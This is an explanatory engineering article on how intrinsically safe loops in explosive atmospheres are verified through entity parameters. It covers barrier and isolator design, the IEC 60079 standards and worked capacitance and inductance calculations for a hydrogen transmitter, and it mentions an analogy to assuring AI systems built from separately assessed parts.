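# Entity parameters: how intrinsically safe loops are verified from separately certified parts, and whether AI systems could be assured the same way

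## Intrinsically safe loops and the reason for separate certificates

Intrinsic safety is a method of protecting electrical instruments in places where the air may contain an explosive gas, vapour or dust. The designer assumes that the explosive mixture surrounds the wiring, and limits the energy in the hazardous area so that no spark or hot component can ignite it, even after certain faults. An older method, still common for motors and lighting, puts ordinary equipment inside a heavy explosion-proof enclosure. Bossert (1987) explains in *Process Control in Hazardous Locations* that the designer of such an enclosure assumes that gas will get in and explode, and makes the walls and joints strong and tight enough to contain the explosion. Intrinsically safe circuits can supply only a little power, so they suit measurement and signalling but not pumps. Svacina and Larson, in a handbook for the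 sensor maker Turck, note that most monitoring equipment needs no more than 24 volts and 100 milliamps.

A pressure transmitter on a hydrogen compressor, for example, is connected by two wires to a control room, where a power supply of about 24 volts feeds it and a computer reads its signal. The transmitter reports the pressure by varying the current it draws between 4 and 20 milliamps. The voltage and current are small in normal operation. The danger comes from the power supply and the computer, which are connected to the mains. A fault in either could send far more energy down the wires to the hydrogen.

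An intrinsically safe interface makes it unnecessary to certify the computer and other control-room equipment. Certifying that equipment would be a poor solution because, as Towle (1996) points out in *Shunt-Diode Safety Barriers and Galvanic Isolators*, it is complex, needs to stay flexible and contains considerable power. The interface sits between the control-room equipment and the field wiring. Standards call it associated apparatus, meaning equipment that connects an ordinary circuit to an energy-limited one and keeps the first from endangering the second. A Zener barrier does this with a fuse, a current-limiting resistor and Zener diodes, which limit the voltage by conducting above a set level. A galvanic isolator puts a layer of insulation between the two circuits and passes power and signals across it by transformer, relay or light.

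The complete circuit is called a loop, or an intrinsically safe system in the standards. In this example, the barrier is the source, a few hundred metres of wire are the cable, and the transmitter is the field device, which the standards call intrinsically safe apparatus. Some loops end in a simpler device, such as a switch or a thermocouple. These devices count as simple apparatus, which may be used in a loop without their own certificate because their electrical behaviour is so well defined.

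A loop can ignite hydrogen with a spark or a hot surface. Sparks occur where a circuit opens or closes, such as at a loose terminal or in a chafed cable, and energy stored in the circuit makes them stronger. Inductance, as in a coil, releases stored energy when the circuit opens, and capacitance releases it when the circuit closes. Every cable has some of both. Even without a spark, a small resistor or transistor that absorbs too much power can become hot enough to ignite the gas touching it.

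Sparks and hot surfaces need separate checks because a material may resist one and not the other. Airborne fibres, for example, take a substantial spark to ignite, and Svacina and Larson say the most important requirement for them is that surface temperature stay below 165 °C. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2008) therefore requires assessing the spark at every point where the circuit might break or connect, and the temperature of every surface the gas might reach. It adopts the 2006 edition of the international standard IEC 60079-11 unchanged.

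Three more terms describe how strict the assessment has to be. Gas groups sort gases by ease of ignition. Group IIC, the most easily ignited, includes hydrogen, so the loop on the compressor has to meet the tightest limits. A fault is a defect in any component, connection or insulation on which safety depends, except parts so unlikely to fail that the standard allows assessors to treat them as infallible. The level of protection specifies how many faults the circuit must tolerate without becoming able to ignite the gas, which is two for ia, one for ib, and none for ic, which covers normal operation only. Assessors treat a cut, shorted or earthed field cable as part of normal operation, so even an ic loop has to remain safe when its cable is damaged in these ways.

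### Approving a whole loop, or its parts

A certifier can examine the barrier and the transmitter together and approve the pair, which is called loop approval or system approval. According to the instrument supplier Omega, a loop approval specifies exact part numbers and allows no deviation from them. A plant that wants another maker's transmitter, or whose barrier is no longer made, has to find a different approved combination or pay for a new examination.

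Even so, a list of part numbers could not describe the whole loop, because the certifier did not know how far apart the two items would be. According to Svacina and Larson, the approval either specified the wire and its maximum length, or stated how much capacitance and inductance the cable could add and let the installer choose the wire. In the second case, two numerical limits had already replaced the part number for the cable.

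Entity approval extends that treatment to the other pieces. A laboratory examines each item alone and assigns limits, called entity parameters, to its terminals. For a source, these are the highest voltage and current it can deliver under fault conditions and the largest capacitance and inductance that may be connected to it. For a field device, they are the highest voltage and current it can safely receive and the capacitance and inductance it presents to the circuit. International practice adds a power limit on each side. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted defines the entity concept as a "method used to determine acceptable combinations of intrinsically safe apparatus and associated apparatus" using "intrinsically safe parameters assigned to connection facilities", meaning terminals. That wording dates from 2006, two editions before the current one.

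The practical difference shows in the control drawing, the manufacturer's document setting out what may connect to its product. If the drawing gives electrical limits instead of catalogue numbers, Bossert explains, the product has entity approval. The integrator, who assembles the parts into a working loop, can then wire one company's transmitter to another company's barrier even if nobody has tested the two together. Svacina and Larson warn that a loop that passes the comparison of these limits will not cause an explosion but may still fail to work, for instance because the barrier leaves the transmitter too little voltage. Towle advises a laboratory trial of any untried combination for the same reason.

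The saving grows with the size of the market. If 50 sources and 200 field devices are on sale, they make 50 × 200 = 10,000 possible pairs, each of which would need its own loop approval before a plant could use it. Entity approval needs 50 + 200 = 250 certificates. To offer a 201st field device with every source, its maker would need 50 further examinations under loop approval but only one under entity approval.

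The method saves somewhat less work than these figures imply, because no plant wants all 10,000 pairs, and certifiers under the old arrangement examined only those that a manufacturer expected to sell. Somebody still has to compare the limits for every loop, but this now takes a few lines of arithmetic instead of a laboratory examination, and the integrator does it instead of the certifier. Anyone who assembles an AI system from a model, tools and safeguards that different organisations have assessed faces the same multiplication of pairs, but has no agreed set of limits to compare.

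### Where the entity concept came from

Intrinsic safety began with colliery bells. Miners in South Wales signalled to the winch operator above ground by shorting two bare wires with a shovel, which completed a battery circuit and rang a bell. On 14 October 1913 an explosion in Glamorganshire killed 439 miners. Svacina and Larson record that the investigation of its cause was inconclusive, but Bossert, who also describes an explosion in 1912, says the signalling system was the accepted cause of both. The bell's coil stored energy while the current flowed and could release it as a spark at the bare wires when the miner lifted his shovel. People had overlooked the coil when they assumed that the low voltage and current made the bells safe in gas. The danger depended on the bell as well as the battery, which helps explain why early certifiers wanted to examine the whole circuit.

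The technique moved above ground slowly. Hutcheon (1982), in *Intrinsic Safety Rules OK for Process Instrumentation (Part 1)*, dates the first certificate for surface use to 1936 and the first formal standard to 1945, and holds that intrinsic safety became established only in the 1960s. According to Svacina and Larson, other industries were using it successfully by the late 1950s, but each application required extensive engineering.

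In the United States, Factory Mutual, an organisation that tests equipment for industrial insurers, began to approve intrinsically safe equipment in 1964. Miller (1973), in *Factory Mutual Approval or Intrinsically Safe Electrical Equipment*, reports that Factory Mutual based its requirements on data from European test agencies and on RP12.2, a recommended practice of the Instrument Society of America (ISA). Svacina and Larson write that ISA published RP12.2 in 1965, so the earliest approvals presumably relied on a draft.

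Bossert credits the Zener barrier with making the entity concept possible. Towle dates the idea of the barrier to 1958 and its first approval to 1961, when chemical plants were starting to install process-control computers. Bossert does not explain the connection, but the barrier's design suggests a reason. Without an interface, the energy that could reach a transmitter depended on the internal design of the instrument powering it, so a certifier had to study that instrument. A barrier fixes the highest voltage and current at its own terminals, whatever equipment is behind it, provided that the voltage on the ordinary side stays below a stated maximum. A certifier can then use a few numbers instead of studying the control-room equipment. Isolators can do this too, and analogue isolators were available as early as 1953, but Towle remarks that makers usually design an isolator for one job,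 whereas the same barrier serves many. That would make a general statement of limits more useful for barriers.

The year of the first entity approval is uncertain. Bossert gives a cause but no date, Svacina and Larson's decade-by-decade history of intrinsic safety omits the entity concept, and no known primary source gives the year. The concept was in use by March 1987, when Bossert described it to an ISA seminar in Winnipeg. He said that Canada used it only to a limited extent and that he expected its use to grow. If he is right about the cause, the concept came after the barrier, which puts the first approval between 1961 and 1987.

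The entity concept seems to have originated in North America, where the early documents that use the term were produced. ISA published a 27-page technical report on it, *Intrinsically Safe System Assessment Using the Entity Concept* (1995). The evidence doesn't establish that Factory Mutual originated the concept, despite its early start. The motive for the concept is clearer. Bossert stresses the user's freedom to choose components, and ISA likewise presents the method as a way to mix and match equipment without relying only on pre-approved systems. This freedom became more valuable in the 1980s, when, according to Svacina and Larson, European manufacturers brought a variety of intrinsically safe products to North America and so increased the number of pairs a customer might want. By 2006 the international standard defined the concept.

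### The standards now in force

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the IEC 60079 series on explosive atmospheres, three parts of which cover different aspects of intrinsic safety. Independent bodies, rather than the IEC, issue the certificates.

| Standard | Subject | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60079-11:2023 | Apparatus | Construction and testing of field devices and associated apparatus |
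| IEC 60079-25, edition 3.1 (September 2025) | Systems | Assessment and documentation of the assembled loop |
| IEC 60079-14 | Installation | Selection of equipment, wiring and initial inspection on site |

Laboratories examine barriers and transmitters against Part 11 of the IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023). This seventh edition of Part 11 replaced the 2011 edition. It refers to Part 25 for the requirements on complete systems.

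The current text of Part 25 of IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2025) combines the 2020 third edition with later corrections and an amendment. It covers cables, earthing, loops with one or more power sources, and predefined systems such as FISCO, which fixes the limits for digital instrument networks in advance. It also has a clause on systems containing apparatus that nobody has evaluated separately under Part 11, so a loop can still be assessed as a whole when there are no certificates to compare.

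Part 25 also requires a descriptive system document, the written record of what the loop contains. Until 2020 the system designer had to sign and date it. The third edition removed that requirement along with the definition of "system designer", and IEC lists both changes as minor or editorial.

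## What the certificate of a barrier or isolator states

Each limit on a barrier's certificate follows from a few components inside the barrier. The Zener barrier that feeds the pressure transmitter on the hydrogen compressor, for example, has a voltage limit of 28 V and a resistance of 300 Ω. The 2006 text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted gives the method for calculating the barrier's limits, and the 2023 edition changed some of the details.

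### Inside a Zener barrier

Current from the control room passes through a fuse and then a resistor to the field wiring. Zener diodes connect the point between the fuse and the resistor to earth. In normal operation the supply voltage is too low to make the diodes conduct, so the transmitter's 4 to 20 milliamps flow straight through. At 20 milliamps, the voltage drop across the resistor is 300 Ω × 0.020 A = 6 V.

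Suppose a fault in the control room puts 250 V mains on the barrier's input. When the voltage exceeds the diodes' clamping level, they conduct heavily and hold the point between the fuse and the resistor at no more than 28 V. When the mains reverses, they conduct in the forward direction and hold that point within about a volt of earth. The fault current flows through the fuse and the diodes to earth until the fuse blows. Throughout, the field wiring receives at most 28 V through 300 Ω.

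The fuse protects the diodes. It melts too slowly to prevent a spark, but without it the mains current would burn the diodes out, and they might then stop clamping. The standard requires evidence that the diodes survive until the fuse melts. If the diode manufacturer's data do not show this, a tester passes five pulses of current through each type of diode. Each pulse lasts 50 microseconds, or longer if the fuse takes longer to melt. The pulse current is the peak mains voltage divided by the total resistance of the cold fuse and any dependable resistor in series with it. Mains of 250 V peaks at 354 V, so a 10 Ω fuse would give about 35 A, and a 28 V diode would absorb roughly a kilowatt during each pulse.

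A smaller overvoltage may never blow the fuse, so the diodes have to survive it indefinitely. Assessors assume that a fuse can carry 1.7 times its rated current without melting. A 50 mA fuse could therefore pass 85 mA, which would dissipate 2.4 W in a 28 V diode. The standard requires a safety factor of 1.5, so the diode needs a rating of about 3.6 W.

The barrier also has to stay safe when its own parts fail. A diode that fails as a short circuit connects the field wire to earth, which stops the loop working but leaves it safe. A diode that fails as an open circuit no longer limits the voltage, so the maker fits at least two diodes, or chains of diodes, in parallel. For level ia, two are enough only if the maker heats every diode to 150 °C for two hours, applies current pulses and checks its voltage before and after. The resistor has no duplicate because assessors accept that certain types,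 such as film and wire-wound resistors, can fail only by going open-circuit, which cuts off the current. To qualify, the resistor must have a margin of at least 1.5 on voltage and power.

The maker then encapsulates the components or closes them in a case that nobody can reopen, because fitting a larger fuse would invalidate the calculation. When the internal fuse blows, the whole barrier has to be replaced.

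### Why the barrier needs a sound earth

The diodes limit the voltage between the field wire and the barrier's own earth terminal. If the earth wire has come off, the fault current cannot flow through them to earth, and the mains voltage reaches the field wiring through the fuse and resistor. A damaged cable touching the steel frame of the compressor would then spark at 250 V.

A poor earth connection can also be dangerous. If 20 A flows through a 1 Ω path to earth before the fuse blows, the barrier's earth terminal rises 20 V above the surrounding steelwork. The field wire can then be 48 V above the steel, even though the diodes correctly hold it 28 V above that terminal. Verhappen (2013), in *Device Protection in the Danger Zone*, writes that installers normally take the excess energy to ground through a low-impedance bus bar. He adds that because the barrier depends on the plant's earth,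 that earth is also the main potential source of noise in the signal.

The 2006 text requires the barrier to have a separate earth terminal, or an insulated earth wire of at least 4 mm², in addition to any signal terminal at earth potential. A certifier can check this in the laboratory, but the plant has to build and maintain the rest of the path to earth.

### How an isolator does without that earth

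A galvanic isolator blocks the fault current instead of diverting it. As long as the insulation between its two sides holds, mains voltage on the control-room side has no conducting path to the field wiring.

Much of the assessment of an isolator is therefore about insulation. Assessors accept that a transformer will not short between its input and output windings if the maker has placed them side by side or on separate legs of the core, or has put solid insulation or an earthed copper screen between them. Each mains transformer must also withstand a factory test of at least 2,500 V between those windings. An optocoupler, in which a small lamp signals to a light sensor across a gap, needs protection against overload because overheating could destroy its insulation. Under the 2006 text, a fuse and a single Zener diode on the control-room side are sufficient protection.

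Insulation does not limit the power the transformer transfers, so even a healthy transformer could deliver several watts into a shorted field cable. A fault in the circuit driving it could raise its output. Verhappen explains that the isolator therefore has its own network of diodes and resistors on the field side, similar to the one in a barrier. These diodes can be connected directly between the two field wires, where they limit the voltage between the wires whatever the condition of the plant's earth.

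A certificate from the German testing company DEKRA for an isolator made by R. Stahl states that the isolator's intrinsically safe circuits are separate from earth and from all other circuits. TÜV NORD's *EU-Type Examination Certificate* for a Pepperl+Fuchs instrument specifies separation up to a peak of 375 V, slightly above the 358 V peak of 253 V mains. Isolators generally don't need an earth connection, but those that rely on an earthed screen inside the transformer do, to carry the fault current if a winding touches the screen.

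### The limits on voltage, current and power

Uo is the highest voltage that can appear at the field terminals. The assessor calculates it from the upper limit of the diodes' voltage tolerance. In the 2006 text's example, a diode sold as 10 V ± 10% counts as 11 V. A barrier with a Uo of 28 V therefore contains diodes with a nominal voltage somewhat below 28 V. If the parallel diode chains have different voltages, the assessor uses the highest, because the other chains may have failed.

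For the resistor, the assessor takes the bottom of the tolerance, since a lower resistance lets more current through. A resistor sold as 316 Ω ± 5% counts as 300 Ω. Io, the highest current, flows when the field wires touch and only this resistor limits it:

Io = Uo/R = 28/300 = 0.0933 A, or 93 milliamps.

Few barriers have both the highest possible diode voltage and the lowest possible resistance, so a typical one delivers less than the maximum on its certificate. The assessor still needs both extremes, because the certificate must hold for every unit the factory makes.

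The highest power, Po, is much less than Uo multiplied by Io, which would be 2.6 W. The source cannot supply its full voltage and its full current at once, because any current through the resistor uses up some of the voltage. A few possible loads show the effect:

| Resistance of the load | Voltage across it | Current through it | Power into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Ω (short circuit) | 0 V | 93 mA | 0 W |
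| 100 Ω | 7 V | 70 mA | 0.49 W |
| 300 Ω | 14 V | 47 mA | 0.65 W |
| 900 Ω | 21 V | 23 mA | 0.49 W |
| No load (open circuit) | 28 V | 0 mA | 0 W |

The power peaks when the load has the same resistance as the source. For a load r, the current is Uo/(R + r), so the power is Uo²r/(R + r)². Because (R − r)² cannot be negative, (R + r)² is never less than 4Rr, and the two are equal only when r = R. The power therefore never exceeds

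Po = Uo²/4R = 28²/(4 × 300) = 0.65 W.

The same result can be written as a quarter of Uo × Io, which the IEC confirmed for resistor-limited outputs in an interpretation sheet of September 2025. The IEC added that Po can be lower if, for example, a fuse keeps the sustained current below Io. This makes sense because Po guards against hot surfaces, and a fuse may act before a component heats up, whereas a spark can ignite gas in an instant. DEKRA's isolator certificate fits the formula. It lists 25.2 V, 93 milliamps and 587 milliwatts, and a quarter of 25.2 × 0.093 is 586 milliwatts.

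### Reading the permitted capacitance from the tables

Experiments determine whether a spark ignites gas. In the standard test apparatus, four tungsten wires sweep across a slotted cadmium disc in a chamber of explosive gas, making and breaking the circuit. The gas is about 21% hydrogen in air for group IIC, and about 8% ethylene in air for IIB, whose gases take more energy to ignite. A direct-current circuit passes if it causes no ignition in 400 turns of the wire holder. The curves and tables in the standard summarise many such tests, so an assessor can look up the answer for a simple circuit. The limits they give are approximate. According to the 2006 text, the sensitivity of the apparatus varies, and a circuit that passes according to the curves and tables may still ignite the gas in a test.

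The assessor therefore applies a safety factor of 1.5 for levels ia and ib, both in normal operation and with one fault. The factor drops to 1.0 when the assessor considers a second fault, as ia requires, and it is 1.0 throughout for ic. The assessor applies it to the current in resistive and inductive circuits and to the voltage in capacitive ones. The factor does not apply to temperature assessments, so Po stays at 0.65 W.

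The barrier has to pass on its own before anything is connected to it. At 28 V, the table for IIC permits a short-circuit current of 180 milliamps without a safety factor, or 120 with the factor of 1.5. The barrier's 93 milliamps is within both limits. This lookup works only for a linear source, since a source that limits its current electronically can ignite gas at a much lower current.

A capacitor C charged to a voltage U stores an energy of ½CU². Doubling the voltage quadruples the energy, so the permitted capacitance has to fall steeply as the voltage rises. At 25.2 V, the table's limit for IIC is 390 nanofarads without a margin. To include the margin, the assessor uses the limit for 1.5 × 25.2 = 37.8 V, which is only 107 nanofarads. The table has a separate column with the margin already applied. DEKRA's isolator has a Uo of 25.2 V, and its certificate gives 107 nanofarads for IIC and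 820 nanofarads for IIB, both of which match the table.

The permitted capacitance falls faster with voltage than the energy formula implies. DEKRA certified another R. Stahl interface, type 9167, with a Uo of 15.7 V and a Co of 487 nanofarads for IIC. Going from 15.7 V to 25.2 V multiplies the energy stored in a given capacitance by 2.6, but divides the permitted capacitance by 4.6. The energy needed for ignition is evidently not fixed, probably because a low-voltage spark is so short that the metal contacts absorb much of its heat, so assessors need a table rather than a simple formula.

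For the 28 V barrier, the table gives a Co of 83 nanofarads for IIC and 650 nanofarads for IIB. Kessel's pump manual, *Aqualift F Comfort 400V*, reproduces barrier data and also lists 83 nanofarads for a barrier of 28 V, 93 milliamps and 300 Ω.

### Permitted inductance, and the ratio of inductance to resistance

An inductance L carrying a current I stores energy ½LI², so the permitted inductance falls as the current rises. This is why Lo depends mainly on Io. Much of the curve for IIC follows a constant energy of 40 microjoules. In the standard's worked example, a 100 millihenry coil with a 24 V source reaches the point of ignition at 28 milliamps, when it stores 39 microjoules.

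For the barrier, the factor of 1.5 raises the current from 93 to 140 milliamps, so

Lo = 2 × 0.000040/0.140² = 0.0041 H, or 4.1 millihenries.

Without the safety factor of 1.5 on current, the maximum allowed inductance would be 9.2 millihenries. That is 2.25 times the value with the factor, because the formula squares the current.

Certifiers may read Lo from the curve instead, so published values differ a little from the formula. For type 9167, with an Io of 60 milliamps, the formula gives 9.9 millihenries and DEKRA lists 11. The standard has separate curves for source voltages well below 24 V, and these presumably allow slightly more. Kessel's manual appears to give 3.5 millihenries for the 28 V barrier. Its columns are muddled, but that value is paired with a power of 0.65 W, which fits this barrier. An integrator uses the figure on the certificate of the specific barrier.

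The limit for group IIB is at least four times as high. The 2006 text allows certain electronic cut-offs to let through 20 microjoules for IIC and 80 for IIB, and the same ratio would give the barrier a IIB limit of about 16 millihenries. DEKRA's two values for type 9167 differ by a factor of 4.5.

| Limit | 28 V, 300 Ω barrier, calculated | R. Stahl type 9167, certified by DEKRA |
|---|---|---|
| Uo | 28 V | 15.7 V |
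| Io | 93 mA | 60 mA |
| Po | 0.65 W | 0.233 W |
| Co, group IIC | 83 nF | 487 nF |
| Co, group IIB | 650 nF | 2,950 nF |
| Lo, group IIC | 4.1 mH | 11 mH |
| Lo, group IIB | about 16 mH | 50 mH |

DEKRA heads its list "maximum external capacitance Co or maximum external inductance Lo". The "or" matters because an integrator cannot always use both values in full. In a note on one of its certificates, IBExU, another German certifier, allows this only in certain cases, such as when the inductance and capacitance are spread along a cable.

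A long cable may have more inductance than Lo and still be safe, because its resistance grows with its inductance. A short circuit at the far end of such a cable draws less than 93 milliamps, so the extra inductance stores less energy than the calculation of Lo assumes. Many certificates therefore offer an alternative limit, Lo/Ro, the highest permitted ratio of inductance to resistance.

The ratio follows from the same reasoning as Po. Let the cable have a resistance r and an inductance of k times r. With its far end shorted, it carries Uo/(R + r) and stores ½kr × Uo²/(R + r)². As with power, this is greatest when r = R, where it equals kUo²/8R. Raising the current by 1.5 multiplies the energy by 2.25, and setting the result equal to 40 microjoules gives

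Lo/Ro = (8 × 0.000040 × 300)/(2.25 × 28²) = 0.000054 H/Ω, or 54 microhenries per ohm.

Kessel lists 56, with the same 0.65 W. If a cable's ratio of inductance to resistance is below the limit, and nothing else in the loop adds much inductance, the cable's inductance cannot make the loop unsafe at any length. Its capacitance, which grows with length, still counts toward the Co limit.

### What changed in 2023

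*ATEX-Info* (2025), from the French public institute Ineris, calls the 2023 edition of IEC 60079-11 a major revision in both form and content. SGS's *Navigating the transition from IEC 60079-11 Ed. 6 to Ed. 7* (2025) counts 173 listed changes from the 2011 edition, of which 52 are minor or editorial. But the calculation for a simple barrier is nearly unchanged. The IEC kept the ignition curves and the tables of permitted current and capacitance, and added a set of diagrams as another way to assess sparks.

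Several changes affect the internal design of barriers and isolators. When a level ia barrier has two parallel diode paths, assessors now allow for the failure of one complete path, including its circuit-board tracks. The earlier text considered only the diode. The tracks therefore no longer have to be of a kind that assessors treat as unable to fail. A fuse or resistor, not an electronic current limiter, must protect the diodes in a barrier. Makers of isolators may now use non-optical signal isolators.

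Another change in the 2023 edition allows brief transients above the stated limits, including Uo and Io, and assessors need not take them into account. Strictly, Uo is therefore the highest voltage apart from brief transients. The IEC classes the change as minor or editorial, so it probably regards it as a clarification of existing practice.

### Um and the other conditions

All these limits depend on Um, the highest voltage that may appear on the ordinary side of the device. For type 9167, DEKRA gives 253 V AC, which is 230 V mains plus 10%. The assessor may apply any voltage up to Um, because a lower voltage can be worse if it heats the diodes without blowing the fuse.

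Um can differ between terminals on the same device. TÜV NORD certified a Pepperl+Fuchs device with a Um of 253 V at its relay outputs but only 40 V at its RS232 socket, where a technician might plug in a computer. Whoever connects that computer has to make sure no fault in it can put more than 40 V on the socket.

The fuse must be able to interrupt the largest current the supply can drive through it, a condition that Um does not express. For mains up to 250 V, assessors normally take this current to be 1,500 A. The 2023 edition lets a maker fit a fuse with a lower interrupting capacity if the instructions state the largest current the supply may deliver. An integrator who reads only the table of limits would miss this limit.

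The markings contain other conditions. An IECEx (2023) certificate for an R. Stahl safety barrier includes the code [ia Ga] IIC. The square brackets mean that the level of protection, ia, describes the circuits leading out to the hazardous area, so the code alone does not permit mounting the barrier itself there. The X at the end of the certificate number means that special conditions of use apply.

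The certifier's undertaking for the 28 V barrier depends on the integrator keeping the voltage on the ordinary side at or below Um, earthing the barrier as instructed, staying within its temperature range and observing any special conditions. If the integrator does so, the field terminals will deliver no more than 28 V, 93 milliamps and 0.65 W, even with the number of internal faults that the barrier's level of protection requires it to tolerate. If the capacitance and inductance connected to those terminals also stay within the limits for the gas group, no spark in the field wiring will ignite the gas.

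The certificate does not cover how hot the transmitter gets. A tiny resistor inside it might overheat on much less than 0.65 W, and only examining the transmitter can rule that out.

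## Checking a loop: field device, cable and calculation

The transmitter needs its own certificate because the barrier's limits do not show what happens inside the transmitter's case. A laboratory examines the transmitter on the assumption that whatever feeds it will stay within certain limits. The integrator then has to show that the chosen barrier and cable make that assumption true. Suppose the transmitter on the hydrogen compressor has these limits:

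| Limit | Meaning | Value for the transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Ui | Highest voltage a source may apply | 30 V |
| Ii | Highest current a source may be able to deliver | 200 mA |
| Pi | Highest power a source may be able to deliver | 0.9 W |
| Ci | Capacitance the transmitter adds to the circuit | 12 nF |
| Li | Inductance the transmitter adds to the circuit | Negligible |

### What the transmitter's limits mean

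Ui, Ii and Pi are the worst values the assessor assumed the transmitter's terminals would ever receive, not its normal operating values. Control Design's *How intrinsic safety aims to protect low-energy systems or signals from sensors* (2024) calls them the starting point for all further analysis of the device. The assessor supposes that a source at these limits feeds the transmitter, adds the internal faults that the level of protection requires, and checks for any spark or hot surface that could ignite hydrogen. The transmitter has therefore been found safe only for sources that stay within all three limits. A 32 V source might also be harmless, but nobody has examined that case.

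Each limit guards against different dangers. A higher voltage stores more energy in the transmitter's capacitors and can jump wider gaps on its circuit board. A higher current stores more energy in the transmitter's coils and can overload its tracks and protective components. More power makes small components hotter.

The power limit is often stricter than it looks. A source that supplied 30 V and 200 milliamps at the same moment would deliver 6 W, far above the transmitter's limit of 0.9 W. A resistor-limited source delivers at most a quarter of Uo × Io, but here that is still 1.5 W, so the source would meet the voltage and current limits and fail on power. At 30 V, a resistor-limited source stays within 0.9 W only if its Io is at most 120 milliamps. For this transmitter and a resistor-limited source, the power limit is stricter than the current limit whenever Uo is above 18 V.

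Some certificates omit one or two of these limits. According to the IEC's 2019 committee draft of Part 25, the standard on complete systems, a single parameter occasionally specifies the safety of a field device completely, and the missing ones are then irrelevant. For example, a device with a Ui of 30 V and a dependable 1,000 Ω resistor directly behind its terminals can never draw more than 30 mA or 0.9 W, however much current the source could supply, so it needs no separate limits on current and power.

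A missing Ci or Li needs more care because the calculation requires a value for it. Part 25's rules for capacitance and inductance include a separate clause on unspecified parameters. An integrator who finds a blank should consult that clause or ask the manufacturer rather than assume the value is zero.

### Capacitance that does not reach the terminals

Ci and Li are the capacitance and inductance that the transmitter adds to the field wiring. If a damaged cable shorts, a capacitor inside the transmitter can discharge through the terminals and strengthen the spark, even when the barrier is working correctly.

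The capacitors inside a transmitter may add up to much more than its Ci. The comparison set out in the instrument manual *Reference Manual MAS2600* (2014) includes only the "unprotected internal capacitance" of the field device. Capacitance is protected if something inside the device stops it from discharging quickly into the field wiring. A resistor in series with the capacitor can do this by slowing the discharge. The 2023 edition of Part 11 added a formula for the reduced capacitance, according to the list of changes published by the Bureau of Indian Standards. Diodes can also protect capacitance by letting current into the device but not out. Since level ia allows for two faults, a maker who relies on diodes alone would need three in series, so that one still blocks the current after two have shorted.

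This protection makes many devices usable. A transmitter might need a 1,000-nanofarad capacitor to steady its internal supply, but the 28 V barrier permits only 83 nanofarads for hydrogen. Without the protection, the capacitor alone would exceed that limit, even before any cable was added. The capacitor still stores energy inside the case, so the laboratory has to show that no internal fault can release it as a spark capable of causing ignition.

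Assessors normally assume no faults at level ic, but the 2023 edition has them consider certain faults when they determine Ci and Li. For example, a fault that bypassed a protective resistor could expose capacitance that is not normally present at the terminals.

### Devices without a certificate

Simple apparatus has no Ui, Ii or Pi to compare. A slightly higher voltage could not create a new hazard in a switch, a plain resistor or a junction box. Under the 2006 edition of Part 11, a device that generates electricity, such as a thermocouple or photocell, also counts as simple apparatus if it produces no more than 1.5 V, 100 mA and 25 mW.

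The integrator still has to add any capacitance or inductance in the device to the loop totals, in the same way as Ci and Li. The device may also get hot. A resistance thermometer measures temperature through the changing resistance of a fine wire, and a 100 Ω one could absorb 0.49 W from the 28 V barrier. Nobody has certified its surface temperature, so the integrator must show that 0.49 W will not make it hot enough to ignite the gas. The 2023 edition of Part 11 clarifies that mechanical switches do not need this check.

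Part 25 also treats bare conductors as simple apparatus when people deliberately bridge them in a signalling system, as the South Wales miners did to ring their bells. Today the wires are acceptable in an explosive atmosphere only if the source and everything else in the circuit meet the limits for that atmosphere.

### Finding the values for the cable

Nobody certifies the cable as part of the entity method, but its capacitance often decides whether a loop passes. Cc and Lc are the total capacitance and inductance of the cable, so both grow with its length. The 2019 draft of Part 25 gives the integrator three ways to find them:

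- take the most unfavourable values that the cable manufacturer provides;
- measure a sample of the cable; or
- use default values, if the circuit uses two or three cores of a conventionally constructed cable.

The default capacitance is 200 picofarads per metre. For inductance, the integrator may use 1 microhenry per metre or a ratio of inductance to resistance. These defaults apply whether or not the cable has a screen (a conducting layer around its cores). They come from a draft that the IEC circulated for a vote, so an integrator should confirm them in the published edition before using them on a plant.

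Control Design warns that a cable data sheet will probably give nominal (typical) values, whereas the draft calls for the most unfavourable ones. A reel of cable at the top of its tolerance could have more capacitance than the data sheet lists. The integrator should ask the manufacturer for a guaranteed maximum, or use the default if there is none.

The cable must also keep the loop separate from other circuits. Under Part 25, its insulation has to withstand twice the voltage of the circuit or 500 V AC, whichever is greater. For the 28 V barrier, this means 500 V AC. Each strand of wire in the hazardous area must be at least 0.1 mm thick. The integrator may rely on the manufacturer's statement about insulation, because the standard does not require anyone to verify it.

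Plants often run several loops through one cable, and damage to the cable could connect two of them. Part 25 does not allow such a cable to carry ordinary circuits or intrinsically safe circuits above 90 V. If each circuit has its own conducting screen (Type A), or the cable is fixed in place, protected from damage and carries no circuit above 60 V (Type B), the integrator can check each loop separately. For any other multi-circuit cable (Type C), the integrator has to assess the circuits in combination, and may find that they are no longer intrinsically safe.

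### The five comparisons

With the source, field device and cable values in hand, the integrator makes five comparisons:

| International symbols | North American symbols | What the comparison establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Uo ≤ Ui | Voc ≤ Vmax | The source cannot exceed the voltage assumed for the device |
| Io ≤ Ii | Isc ≤ Imax | The source cannot exceed the current assumed for the device |
| Po ≤ Pi | Po ≤ Pi | The source cannot exceed the power assumed for the device |
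| Ci + Cc ≤ Co | Ci + Ccable ≤ Ca | The circuit has no more capacitance than the source permits |
| Li + Lc ≤ Lo | Li + Lcable ≤ La | The circuit has no more inductance than the source permits |

For voltage, current and power, the source's certificate states the most it can deliver and the device's certificate states the most it can accept. The source's figure must therefore be the lower one. An integrator who thought of extra voltage as spare capacity might wrongly pick a barrier with a higher Uo than the transmitter's Ui.

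The source's certificate limits the total capacitance and the total inductance of the device and cable. We add the device and cable values because a fault can release the energy stored in both.

Control Design and the *Reference Manual MAS2600* require Co and Lo to be greater than the totals, not just equal to them. This distinction could matter only if the two sides matched exactly. The comparison needs no additional safety margin because the assessors applied their safety factors when they set the limits.

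### The hydrogen loop at 300 and 400 metres

Suppose the cable from the barrier to the compressor is 300 m long, and the integrator uses the default values. The cable's capacitance is

Cc = 300 m × 200 pF/m = 60,000 pF, or 60 nanofarads.

The transmitter adds 12 nanofarads, for a total capacitance of 72 nanofarads. The cable's inductance is 300 microhenries, or 0.3 millihenries, and the transmitter adds practically nothing. The barrier's limits are those for group IIC because the gas is hydrogen.

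| Quantity | Barrier | Transmitter and 300 m of cable | Transmitter and 400 m of cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 28 V | 30 V: passes | 30 V: passes |
| Current | 93 mA | 200 mA: passes | 200 mA: passes |
| Power | 0.65 W | 0.9 W: passes | 0.9 W: passes |
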